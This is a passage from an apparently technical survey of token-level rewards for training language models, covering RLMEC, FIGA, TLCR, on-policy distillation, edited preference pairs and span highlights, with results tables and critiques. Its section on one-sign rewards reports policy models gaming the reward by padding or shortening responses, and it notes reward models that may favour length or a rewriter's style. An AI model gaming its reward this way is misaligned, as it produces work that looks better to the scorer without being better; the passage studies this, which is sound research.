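For question answering, Chen and colleagues started from a LLaMA 2 model they had fine-tuned on two multiple-choice datasets, ECQA (common sense) and QASC (school science). They tested on both and on two other science datasets, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. For mathematics, they started from MAmmoTH, a LLaMA 2 model already trained on maths. They tested on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), SVAMP (simpler word problems) and the maths questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

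The RLMEC paper compares its method with PPO using one reward per solution, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The other main comparison is with rejection sampling, in which the policy model writes several solutions and then learns to imitate the right ones. Two variants of rejection sampling add solutions rewritten by either Claude 2 or the rewriter to the training data. The table gives the average accuracy over four tests, in per cent.

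| Training | 7B, questions | 7B, maths | 13B, questions | 13B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 58.89 | 36.95 | 64.70 | 41.04 |
| PPO | 55.69 | 35.78 | 64.61 | 40.86 |
| DPO | 60.42 | 24.49 | 66.43 | 30.11 |
| Rejection sampling | 60.81 | 36.94 | 65.31 | 41.30 |
| Rejection sampling and Claude 2's rewrites | 60.76 | 37.62 | 66.05 | 43.13 |
| Rejection sampling and the rewriter's rewrites | 60.85 | 38.12 | 66.30 | 42.96 |
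| RLMEC | 62.12 | 38.23 | 68.61 | 44.31 |

RLMEC has the best average in every column. It beats PPO by 2.5 to 6.4 points, but PPO is a weak baseline here because it made all four models worse. A 7B version of PPO with a value function also scored below the starting model, at 58.58 and 36.36. DPO lowered the maths models' scores by more than 10 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to poor preference pairs.

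The most informative comparison is with rejection sampling plus the rewriter's rewrites, because that model learned from the same corrections by imitation alone, without token rewards. At 13B, RLMEC leads it by 2.3 points on questions and 1.4 on maths. At 7B, RLMEC leads by 1.3 points on questions, but the maths averages are effectively tied, at 38.23 and 38.12. RLMEC was better on SVAMP and MMLU, and imitation was better on GSM8K and MATH. The largest difference was 0.9 points on SVAMP, or nine questions in a thousand.

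RLMEC also improved the 7B models on tests that the training data did not cover. Scores rose from 52.0 to 56.8 on OpenbookQA and from 47.8 to 49.6 on SVAMP, while further ordinary fine-tuning lowered both slightly. When the trained model still made mistakes, the first one tended to come later in the solution.

### Where the improvement comes from

An ablation on the 13B models removes the parts of RLMEC in turn. The starting model's scores are added here for comparison.

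| Version | ECQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.12 | 62.46 | 56.63 | 41.27 |
| Full RLMEC | 79.49 | 65.19 | 58.15 | 45.07 |
| Without token-level supervision | 78.81 | 64.52 | 58.38 | 44.45 |
| Imitation only | 77.85 | 64.18 | 58.56 | 43.84 |
| Without imitation | 74.34 | 61.32 | 7.35 | 20.12 |

Removing token-level supervision while keeping reinforcement learning and imitation lowers the score by 0.68 points on ECQA (about 15 questions), 0.67 on ARC-Easy (about 16) and 0.62 on MMLU maths (about 6). It raises the GSM8K score by 0.23 points (three questions). Each score has a standard error of between 0.9 and 1.6 points, so no single difference means much. Together, the three small losses and one smaller gain suggest a slight benefit from token-level supervision.

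Most of RLMEC's improvement comes from imitation. Averaged over the four tests, full RLMEC scores 2.9 points higher than the starting model. Imitation alone gains 2.0 points, about 70% of the total. This version has no token-level supervision, so it apparently weights all tokens equally. Adding reinforcement learning without token-level supervision gains another 0.4 points, and adding token-level supervision gains the last 0.4.

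On GSM8K, imitation alone does better than every other version, including full RLMEC. The paper attributes this to overfitting. GSM8K's training problems were in the training data, so a model that overfits does better on GSM8K and worse on MMLU. But ECQA's training questions were also in the data, and imitation alone did worse than full RLMEC on ECQA.

Without imitation, training on token rewards lowers the maths model's GSM8K score to 7.35, from 56.63 before any training, and its MMLU maths score to below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search space, because penalties rule out some tokens but the policy model must still find the right ones among all the rest. The gradient multiplier, which never reaches zero, may also have lowered the scores, but no experiment separates the two causes.

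RLMEC is therefore better evidence for minimally edited training text than for token rewards. The rewrites are valuable because they are correct solutions in the policy model's own words, and the policy model can learn much from them without knowing which tokens changed. Similarly, in the 2020 translation experiment, a single weight for each sentence did nearly as well as separate weights for each word.

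### A rewriter on the policy model's own backbone

Chen and colleagues also tried each size of rewriter with each size of policy model.

| Policy model | Rewriter | Questions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 62.12 | 38.23 |
| 7B | 13B | 61.32 | 37.46 |
| 13B | 7B | 66.40 | 43.74 |
| 13B | 13B | 68.61 | 44.31 |

Each policy model did best with a rewriter built on the same underlying model, or backbone. For the 13B policy model, this could be due to size, because the matching rewriter is also the bigger one. But for the 7B policy model, the bigger rewriter lowered both scores by about 0.8 points. The suggested reason is that models with the same backbone assign similar probabilities, so the rewriter's corrections and scores fit what the policy model would write. Consistent with this, training on the small rewriter's rewrites worked as well as training on Claude 2's, with slightly higher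 scores in three of the four columns of the results table.

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found something similar with newer models. They fine-tuned a 4B Qwen3 model on several kinds of solution, including human ones, those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and the model's own attempts with one step corrected. The corrected attempts had the highest probability under the original model and led to the best results, and the results for the other kinds roughly followed their probability. But a larger corrector proposed better corrections. Solutions reached the right answer 2.87% of the time when a 30B model supplied the replacement step, against 1.56% when the 4B model corrected itself. The best corrector may be a strong model that writes like the policy model, which is roughly what a corrector does when it follows the minimal-edit instruction.

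### Later correctors and scorers

The models in the RLMEC experiments all date from 2023. The 7B starting model solved 51% of the school math problems in GSM8K, whereas Qwen3-8B solves 76% of AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary school students. Newer models also write far longer solutions, which leave many more places for mistakes. Researchers still use both of RLMEC's ideas, correction and scoring, but have mostly developed them separately.

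*InT*, short for intervention training, has the policy model correct its own wrong solutions, without a teacher model or a trained rewriter. The model compares its solution with the reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step only. On 334 problems that it had failed 128 times each, with 32 new tries per problem, the model solved 29 when continuing from the original wrong step and 80 when continuing from the replacement. It solved only 47 when the replacements were written without the reference solution, so a corrector of this kind depends heavily on having one.

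The policy model then learns from the correct beginning and the replacement step before it goes through ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues tested which parts to include in this training by counting how many of 235 problems the model could solve afterwards.

| Fine-tuning text | Problems solved (of 235) |
|---|---|
| Beginning and replacement step | 202 |
| The same, without checking that the replacement can lead to a right answer | 196 |
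| Replacement step only | 162 |
| Beginning, replacement step and the rest of the solution | 111 |

RLMEC's imitation term includes the rest of the solution, and including it did the most harm in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that imitating a complete solution makes the model less likely to explore others. Their solutions were dozens or hundreds of steps long, so the result may not apply to RLMEC's short ones. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model's accuracy on problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad was nearly 14% higher than at the start.

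Other correctors have different targets. In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its reasoning only on problems it already solved consistently. Its reasoning became 46% shorter and its accuracy rose by 0.6 points. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues trained small models to revise physics solutions after feedback on the first error. In the best case, calculation errors fell from 57% to 24%, but conceptual errors fell only from 90% to 69%.

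Scoring has become common under the name of on-policy distillation. The policy model writes a solution, a teacher model computes the probability of each token in it, and the token's reward is

log p_teacher − log p_policy.

If the teacher model gives the token 38 a probability of 0.03 and the policy model gives it 0.5, the reward is −2.8. A harmless word with a probability of 0.2 in both models has a reward of 0, whereas RLMEC's fixed threshold of 0.5 would penalise it in a wrong solution. RLMEC can use a fixed threshold because its rewriter mostly copies the original solution.

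The teacher model needs no training for this and generates no text, so the method takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen team, which raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of distillation. The distillation gain is far larger than the gain from token-level supervision in RLMEC, but it comes from a stronger model's knowledge as well as from finer rewards.

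Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did not use the stronger model in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. Their teacher is the initial policy model with the reference solution in its prompt, so it has much the same information as RLMEC's rewriter but was not trained to rewrite. They compared this method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that gives every token of a solution the same advantage. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score over three maths competitions from 37.1 to 42.5 after 100 training steps, while GRPO's best score was 37.7. GRPO's best score was higher than self-distillation's by 1.3 points with the 4B model and 0.6 points with the 8B model, but GRPO used eight solutions of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while self-distillation used one of 1,024 tokens.

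Longer solutions did not consistently help. Zhao and colleagues explain that later tokens become predictable from the text before them, even with the reference solution in the prompt, so the teacher has less to correct. They also had to limit the influence of single tokens, because the teacher and policy model differed more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones.

The reference solution can harm models that reason at length before they answer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* tested five such models and found that distilling from a teacher that had seen this extra information lowered accuracy by up to 17% (relative), while ordinary distillation raised it. The damage seems to arise at points where the model could still continue in several ways.

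The closest successor to RLMEC's trained scorer is *Meet Students Where They Are* (November 2026). Its teacher model is first trained to continue the policy model's unfinished solutions. It earns a reward if the final answer is right, whether it repairs the faulty reasoning or abandons it. After this training, its probabilities serve as targets for the policy model's tokens. RLMEC's rewriter was never trained on wrong beginnings, but this teacher model was trained on many, so it should be more likely to go back and correct the 38 after "3 boxes hold 38 eggs". The training needs only an answer that a program can check, with no reference solution and no search for the first error.

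## Preference data minimally edited by a language model

Requests for advice or explanations rarely come with the reference solutions that RLMEC needs, but developers often have preference pairs for them. Two systems from mid-2024 derive token-level rewards from these pairs by having a language model minimally edit the worse response. *TLCR* turns the edits into token labels and trains a classifier on them. Xu and colleagues' reward model instead learns by comparing the response before and after the edit, without token labels. Since most of the text is the same, it learns almost entirely from the changed tokens.

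### Fixed weights in FIGA

TLCR's labelling rule follows FIGA, an earlier method that doesn't use reinforcement learning, which Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Imitation*. They collected 17,333 prompts that Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, had answered badly. ChatGPT revised each answer as little as possible, using a good answer to the same prompt as a guide. The revisions took 39 edits on average, compared with the 76 needed to turn the bad answer into the good one.

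The policy model learns from both versions at once. Training minimises

L = −α Σ log p(new tokens) + β Σ log p(removed tokens),

where the new tokens are those that ChatGPT added or used as replacements, and the removed tokens are those it deleted or replaced. α is 1, β is 0.5, and unchanged tokens have no weight. If ChatGPT corrected the egg answer, the loss would have only four terms, for 36, 26, 38 and 28.

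The second sum keeps lowering the probability of a removed token, however low it already is. The 2020 translation objective has the same flaw. To keep training stable, Guo and colleagues penalised only the removed tokens to which the policy model gave a probability above about 0.55. Their ablations show that the results depend heavily on this restriction.

| Version | Average of seven measures |
|---|---|
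| Alpaca-7B before training | 31.7 |
| FIGA | 34.9 |
| No penalty on removed tokens | 34.2 |
| Penalty on every removed token | 28.1 |
| No penalty, ChatGPT picks the important new tokens | 31.6 |
| Good answers in place of ChatGPT's revisions | 31.1 |

Penalising every removed token left the model worse than it was before training. Even the selective penalty added only 0.7 points, all of it from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions; the gains and losses on the other six measures cancelled out. Most of FIGA's improvement came from making the new tokens more likely, and selecting those tokens by edit distance worked better than asking ChatGPT to pick them.

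### A classifier trained on GPT-4's edits

FIGA gives every new token the same weight, whether it corrects a fact or adds a comma. It also learns only from texts that ChatGPT has revised. *TLCR* addresses both limits with a classifier that can score any response.

The preference pairs come from a public dataset of 112,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, 40% of which were used to train the classifier. GPT-4 received each prompt with both responses and had to identify why people preferred the better one, then edit the worse one as little as possible to bring it closer to what they wanted. Edit distance then labels each token negative, positive or neutral, as in the egg example, so the classifier also learns to penalise consequential errors such as the 28.

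The classifier, built on Llama 2 7B, reads the prompt and the response up to the token in question. It outputs D, the probability that the token is positive. The training loss for one token is

ℓ = −y log D − (1 − y) log(1 − D),

where y is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one. With y at 0.5, the loss is lowest when D is also 0.5. There it equals 0.69, and at a D of 0.9 it would be 1.20. The classifier therefore learns to output values near 0.5 for ordinary tokens.

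During reinforcement learning, the reward for each token is

r = 2D − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1. If the classifier gave 38 a D of 0.05 in the egg answer, the reward would be −0.9, and a D of 0.52 for "eggs" would give 0.04. PPO works as usual from there, except that it receives a reward at every token and not only at the last. Neither GPT-4 nor a reference answer is necessary at this stage, so the policy model can train on its own new responses to any prompt.

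The classifier was 81.4% accurate on test data. *TLCR* takes this as confirmation that the classifier matches human preferences token by token, but the test labels came from GPT-4's edits, and people had only chosen between whole responses. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens were neutral. If 80% were, labeling every token neutral would be 80% accurate.

Some of the classifier's penalties fall on a single word or part of a number. In an answer that wrongly dated a chief executive's appointment to 2008, it penalised the "08". In another answer, it penalised "samoosa". The paper attributes this penalty to a spelling error, although "samoosa" is a normal spelling in South Africa.

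### Scores on MT-Bench

MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 marks the answers from 1 to 10. Every model in this comparison started from Llama 2 7B, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

| Training | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only (starting model) | 3.90 |
| PPO, edited pairs, one score per response | 4.21 |
| DPO | 4.33 |
| FIGA | 4.35 |
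| PPO, original pairs, one score per response | 4.68 |
| ReMax (a simpler relative of PPO), one score per response | 4.76 |
| PPO, fixed token rewards of −1, 0 and +1 | 4.89 |
| TLCR | 5.04 |

The second row controls for the possibility that GPT-4's edits might have helped just by adding good text to the data, since GPT-4 is a far stronger model than Llama 2. An ordinary reward model trained on pairs of the worse response and GPT-4's edit of it scored 0.47 points below PPO on the original pairs. Token rewards derived from the same edits scored 0.83 points higher than this control, so the edits seem to be useful mainly because they show which tokens needed changing.

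Fixed rewards achieve most of that difference, 0.68 points. These also come from the classifier, with +1 for a D above 0.6, −1 for a D below 0.4 and 0 in between. A token with a D of 0.61 has the same fixed reward as one with 0.99, whereas their continuous rewards are 0.22 and 0.98. The continuous version's lead of 0.15 over the fixed version is small for a test with 80 questions. But on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, GPT-4 preferred the continuous version's answer to the fixed version's 61% of the time, well beyond what chance would produce. It preferred TLCR to ordinary PPO 77% of the time.

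Because GPT-4 both edited the training data and judged the results, TLCR may have learned GPT-4's preferences. A small test with people suggests that this doesn't fully explain TLCR's results. Five annotators saw answers from four of the models to each of 100 prompts and chose TLCR's 45% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. TLCR's responses also scored 4.13 on the ordinary reward model, which wasn't used to train it. That is close to the 4.28 of the PPO model trained on that score and well above the 3.04 of the fixed version.

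### Gaming rewards of only one sign

*TLCR* also tested setting either the negative or the positive rewards to zero. The policy model's responses kept getting longer without negative rewards and got shorter without positive ones. In both cases, the model's probabilities moved much further from the starting model's than they did with both kinds of reward.

If no token can have a negative reward, adding a token never lowers a response's total reward. With an average reward of 0.1 per token, a response of 100 tokens gets a total of 10 and one of 300 tokens gets 30, whether or not the extra 200 tokens are useful. If no token can have a positive reward, every added token risks a penalty, so the shortest response is the safest.

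Because token rewards can be positive or negative, padding should add almost no reward, but only if the classifier gives filler a D of 0.5. At 0.52, each filler token has a reward of 0.04, so fifty of them add 2, as much as turning two tokens from fully negative to neutral. The classifier handles padding well in one of the paper's examples, where a response lists the first ten prime numbers and then repeats the list several times. The rewards are positive for the first list and negative for the repetitions.

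### A reward model for near-identical responses

Xu and colleagues leave out the labelling step. They gave Claude 2 the prompt and only the worse response, and asked it to make the response more helpful while leaving most of it unchanged. They then paired the original worse response with Claude 2's edit, which served as the better response. They dropped the original better response, so the dataset stayed the same size. Such pairs can also start from human highlights, if a model then rewrites the highlighted parts.

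In the paper's main example, a response names oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The edit replaces iron with aluminium, which is correct, and then has to replace a later sentence saying that iron is vital for forming many minerals. That sentence was reasonable in itself, but it depended on the earlier mistake of listing iron among the three.

The reward model gives every token a reward, and the reward of a response is the average over its tokens. Training uses the usual formula for preference pairs, which depends only on the difference between the two averages. Suppose the original has T tokens and the edited version has T′. Let S be the total reward of the unchanged tokens, O the total for the removed tokens and N the total for the new ones. Then

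R(original) = (S + O) / T,

R(edited) = (S + N) / T′,

and the difference is

R(edited) − R(original) = S (1/T′ − 1/T) + N/T′ − O/T.

If both versions have the same length, 1/T′ − 1/T is zero and S drops out, which leaves (N − O)/T. In the egg answer, both versions have eleven tokens. If 36 and 26 have a reward of 1, and 38 and 28 have −1, the difference is 4/11, or 0.36, whatever the rewards of the other nine tokens are. Training can then increase the difference only by raising the rewards of 36 and 26 or lowering those of 38 and 28, so the reward model learns which tokens matter without token labels.

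This cancellation assumes that an unchanged token has the same reward in both versions. That is certain only before the first edit, because the text up to that point is identical. "Eggs" follows 38 in one version and 36 in the other, so the reward model can score it differently in each. The model could satisfy the loss by penalising the full stop at the end of the wrong version instead of 38. Xu and colleagues expect unchanged tokens to keep a consistent reward, but acknowledge that they can't prove that their way of allocating rewards works.

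### What is left when the lengths differ

Minimal edits often change an answer's length. Suppose the edit of the egg answer also adds four words, so the second sentence reads "Selling 10 leaves 26 eggs to sell later." The edited version then has 15 tokens, and the factor in front of S is 1/15 − 1/11, or −0.024. The table shows the difference between the two averages when the four added words have a reward of 0 and the numbers keep their earlier rewards.

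| Reward of each unchanged token | Difference, 11 and 11 tokens | Difference, 11 and 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

When the lengths differ, the reward model can double the difference by lowering the rewards of nine tokens that nobody objected to. The loss pushes each of these down 1 − T/T′ times as hard as it pushes 38 down, which is 27% here. Its total push on the nine is stronger than its total push on 38 and 28. If an edit shortens the response, the loss instead pushes the unchanged tokens up.

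This is a realistic case. In one edit that Xu and colleagues print, Claude 2 expanded an explanation of machine learning from 89 words to 138, partly by adding a closing sentence. If each word were one token, each unchanged token would be pushed 36% as strongly as each removed token. An unchanged token's reward may recover over many pairs if some edits lengthen responses and others shorten them. But asking a model to make a response "more helpful" probably lengthens it more often than it shortens it.

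Summing the rewards instead of averaging them would make S cancel at any length, but the reward model could then learn that longer is better and nothing else, which is a worse problem. If it gave every token a reward of 1, the 15-token version would score 4 points higher than the 11-token one. With averages, the two versions would get the same score.

### Three win rates

Xu and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA 7B on a public testbed. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the testbed to make research on preference data cheap by replacing human annotators with language models. The measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 test prompts.

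| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO, original pairs, one score per response | 46.5 ± 1.8 |
| PPO, edited pairs, one score per response | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| PPO, edited pairs, token rewards | 51.6 ± 1.8 |

The margin of 1.8 is one standard error, which for 805 comparisons with a win rate near one half is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805), or 1.76%. The last two rows differ by 0.4 points, much less than one standard error, so the experiment gives no evidence that token rewards improve the responses. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit either, because it could easily have missed a true difference of two or three points.

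The first two rows differ by 4.7 points, nearly twice the standard error of such a difference (about 2.5 points). This would be fair evidence for the edited data if the same judge had scored both rows. But the paper takes its baseline figure from Dubois and colleagues, who used 13 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, while Claude judged the two new models. Changing the judge can shift a win rate by more than 4.7 points. In AlpacaFarm's results, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 61% of the time according to the simulated annotators and 53% according to people. For LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning, the simulated rate was 37% and the human rate 44%. Claude may also have favoured models that had learned from Claude 2's edits.

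Length is another possible explanation. Dubois and colleagues found that both people and simulated annotators prefer longer responses, and PPO more than doubled the average response length in their experiments. If Claude 2's edits usually add text, a reward model trained on them can learn to favour length, and so raise the win rate without improving the responses in any other way.

A reward model trained on the edited pairs picked the better response 85.2% of the time, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the original pairs. However, Claude 2 wrote the changes in every preferred response, so the reward model may partly have learned to recognise Claude 2. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids pairs in which a model wrote one of the two responses for this reason. The responses in such pairs differ in author, length and style as well as in correctness, and a reward model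 learns all of these differences. A truly minimal edit reduces the problem, but a 49-word expansion still leaves many differences in style for the reward model to learn.

### Two ablations that disagree

Both papers include a version with edited pairs and one score per response, and their results point in opposite directions.

| Reward model | *TLCR* (MT-Bench) | Xu and colleagues (win rate, %) |
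|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, one score | 4.68 | 46.5 |
| Edited pairs, one score | 4.21 | 51.2 |
| Edited pairs, token rewards | 5.04 | 51.6 |

In TLCR, the edited pairs are worse than the originals unless they are used for token rewards. In the other experiment, the edited pairs appear to provide almost all of the improvement, and token rewards make little difference.

The quality of the original pairs may explain part of this. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators reverse a quarter of their preferences at random to imitate human inconsistency. Claude 2's edits are probably improvements more than three quarters of the time, so replacing the original pairs removes much of this deliberate noise. TLCR's original pairs contained real human choices, which are also inconsistent but had no added errors. Replacing them also discarded the responses that people had preferred.

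The token rewards also differ. TLCR's classifier has a target of 0.5 for every unchanged token. The other reward model has no target for any token, and when lengths are unequal, its loss pushes unchanged tokens in an arbitrary direction, so its token rewards may be poorer. Neither paper has an experiment that could separate these explanations, and the problem with the judge remains.

A third experiment, without token rewards, suggests that the value of edited pairs depends on the training objective. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on several sets of pairs for the same 32,000 prompts and compared DPO with a new objective, APO-zero. DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between the two responses, which can happen even if both become less likely. APO-zero explicitly makes the better response more likely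 and the worse one less likely. The table gives the best improvement in 18 rounds of training, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses by Llama 3, GPT-4 Turbo picks the better | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Llama 3's response and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Llama 3's response and GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −5.00 | −1.70 |

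The revised pairs gave the best result with APO-zero and almost no improvement with DPO. On a second set of questions from the same benchmark, the contrast nearly disappeared. The revised pairs led by 0.6 points with APO-zero and trailed by 0.15 with DPO. The result in the last row was more consistent, with losses on both sets under both objectives. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the preferred responses in that row, but from scratch, so the quality of its writing can't account for the benefit of the revisions. The revisions seem to help because they stay close to the policy model's own responses.

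The revisions were only loosely minimal, though. A revision and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, slightly more than the 39% shared by two separate Llama 3 responses. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of restaurants in Paris from two to three but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Token labels derived from such revisions would mark many harmless words.

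### Weighting the edited tokens in a ranking loss

A reward model can also learn from edits if each edited token counts for more than an unchanged one. Li and Wan (2026), in *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, did this for the task of correcting a sentence with as few changes as possible. Their reward model ranks candidate corrections written by the policy model. In each of 188,000 pairs, the better candidate is the one with the smaller edit distance to a reference correction.

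A program aligns each candidate with the faulty sentence and sets a weight w for every token. The first token of an edit has a weight of 6, any further tokens of the edit have 3, and unchanged tokens have 1. If the candidate deletes something, the token after the gap has the weight of 6, so deletions leave a trace in the text. The reward model gives each token a score s, and the candidate's token-based score is the weighted average

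R = Σ w s / Σ w.

In a 20-token candidate with one two-token edit, the edited tokens have a combined weight of 9 out of 27, a third of the total. With equal weights, they would make up a tenth.

The reward model also produces an ordinary score for the whole sentence. Training applies a ranking loss to both the token scores and the sentence scores, and adds a margin loss that penalizes a gap between the two sentence scores smaller than a set minimum. Reinforcement learning then uses only the sentence score, but learning to produce the token scores changes the network that both kinds of score share.

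To test this, Li and Wan had each version of the reward model choose the best of 16 candidates. F0.5 combines the share of edits that are right with the share of errors found, and gives more weight to the share of edits that are right.

| Version of the reward model | F0.5 |
|---|---|
| Sentence score only | 57.32 |
| With the margin loss | 57.67 |
| With margin and token losses, all weights 1 | 56.89 |
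| With margin and token losses, edited tokens 3 | 57.76 |
| With margin and token losses, edited tokens 6 and 3 | 58.15 |

A token loss with equal weights did worse than no token loss at all. Li and Wan attribute this to the unchanged tokens, which are so numerous that they outweigh the edited ones. This could also partly explain the weak results of token rewards in the AlpacaFarm experiment, where all tokens counted equally. With the best weights, the token loss added about half a point. After reinforcement learning, the full system scored 61.29, compared with 57.33 for a system whose reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 for anything else. Most of that difference presumably comes from having graded scores.

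The reward model also learned to penalise over-editing. One test sentence lacked a preposition meaning "through". The correct repair scored 3.36, and a repair that used a synonym scored 3.22. The unedited sentence scored 2.06, but a candidate that supplied the preposition and also deleted a harmless particle scored only 0.66.

Other recent methods put the weights directly into DPO, without a reward model. *TD-DPO* (2026), developed to make a model less sycophantic in conversations about autism therapy, finds the edited tokens by comparing the two responses in a pair. It changes the weights only in the rejected response, so that the penalty falls mainly on the tokens that needed editing. *GAW-PO* (2026) doesn't rely on edits, so it can also use pairs of independently written responses. It gives each token in the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers the weight if its estimates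 suggest that penalising the token would also make the preferred behaviour less likely.

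## People highlighting spans in long answers

An annotator can highlight a problem without knowing how to fix it, and in the Heidelberg study, marking errors was much faster than correcting them. But that study used single sentences. In an answer of several paragraphs, one annotator may highlight a date and another the whole paragraph around it.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) turned highlights in longer answers into rewards for PPO. Their policy model, T5-large, used a few Wikipedia passages to answer ambiguous factual questions. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen crowd workers, chosen from about 70 candidates with a test, then checked its answers to about 3,350 other questions, one answer per question.

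### Three categories of error

The workers looked for three categories of error, each with its own unit of text. A sub-sentence here is a part of a sentence that ends at a comma or semicolon.

| Category | Unit that gets a label | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

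Workers were told to keep spans as short as possible. Irrelevance took precedence over factual errors, so they didn't check the facts in irrelevant spans. When an answer lacked information, they marked the sentences in the Wikipedia passages that it should have used. About three quarters of the highlights fell into the first category, and three quarters of the answers lacked some information.

Two workers checked the same 300 answers independently. They rarely chose the same start and end for a span, but they usually agreed on whether a sub-sentence or sentence contained an error, which is why Wu and colleagues chose those units. The percentages include agreement by chance. Nearly half of the sub-sentences in the training data have an error label, so two workers who guessed at that rate would agree on about half of them.

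Highlights are therefore expanded before training. If a worker marks only the 38 in the egg answer, the whole sentence "3 boxes hold 38 eggs." gets the label. Wu and colleagues threw out spans marked irrelevant if they were shorter than five words, because most contained little information or came from overly strict workers.

Checking one answer and writing a corrected version took about six minutes, as did ranking four answers to the same question. Both tasks paid $1.65 on average. The paper concludes that highlights cost no more than rankings. That is true per question, but a ranking covers four answers instead of one.

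### A reward at the end of each segment

Each category has its own reward model. The relevance model takes as input the question and the answer, with a separator before every sub-sentence. At each separator, it outputs −1 if it predicts an error in the sub-sentence that follows and +1 if it doesn't. The factual model does the same for whole sentences and also takes the passages as input. The completeness model scores the whole answer. It is trained on pairs of answers, which a program ranks by how well they cover the passage sentences that the worker's corrected version covers.

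The reward for token t is

rₜ = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(t) − β log(p_θ / p_start).

Rₖ(t) is the output of reward model k if one of its segments ends at token t, and zero otherwise. The weights w are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalises the policy model for moving away from its starting point by comparing the token's current probability with its original one.

Suppose the factual model flags only the first sentence of the egg answer, and the relevance model flags nothing. The first full stop gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, plus 0.3 times the completeness score. The other nine tokens get only the β term. The penalty falls on a correct full stop, so PPO's value function still has to learn that 38 caused it. But the penalty comes two tokens after the mistake, which makes the cause easier to learn than with a single score at the end.

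### Earlier rewards and better answers

A separate experiment on toxic language comes close to isolating the effect of earlier rewards. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and Perspective, a public toxicity detector, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. One version of training gave each full text a reward of 1 minus its toxicity. The other gave each sentence a reward equal to the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity after it was added. Over a whole text, these differences add up to a constant minus the final toxicity, so both versions reward the same result and differ only in timing.

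With sentence rewards, the most toxic of four continuations scored 0.081 on average, compared with 0.130 for the single reward and 0.192 for the untrained model. The text also stayed more fluent. However, the timing of the rewards may not explain the whole difference, because the single-reward version had a β three times as high, which tends to keep toxicity up. Wu and colleagues chose the two values to bring both versions to a similar fluency.

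For the questions, they compared PPO on highlights with PPO on rankings.

| Training | Sub-sentences without relevance errors (%) | Sentences without factual errors (%) | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human answers only | 51.3 | 74.9 | −0.05 |
| PPO on rankings | 48.2 | 78.1 | 0.10 |
| PPO on highlights | 51.3 | 81.6 | 0.14 |

The scores come from the reward models that trained the last system, so they are biased towards it. Workers who compared answers to 200 test questions also found it better, but by less. They judged its answer more complete than the ranking version's for 19.5% of the questions and less complete for 9.5%. For overall quality, it won 61 comparisons, lost 49 and tied the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

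The reward models reproduced the workers' judgments imperfectly. The relevance model judged 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factual model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly. Based on the training data, calling every sentence correct would be right about 68% of the time. The model trained on rankings picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 70.9% for the completeness model. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the vagueness of overall quality, but a program ranked the completeness pairs by a fixed rule, which is easier to learn than human preferences.

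Separate categories also let developers accept more of one fault to reduce another. Removing the relevance model made answers 76% longer, with large parts copied from the passages. Without the factual model, answers were 23% shorter and often contained invented facts.

### Disliked spans as instructions for a rewrite

Highlights can also mark what a model should rewrite. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators saw the answers in pairs, highlighted what they liked and disliked, ticked reasons from a list (such as "It's too wordy"), and then chose the better answer.

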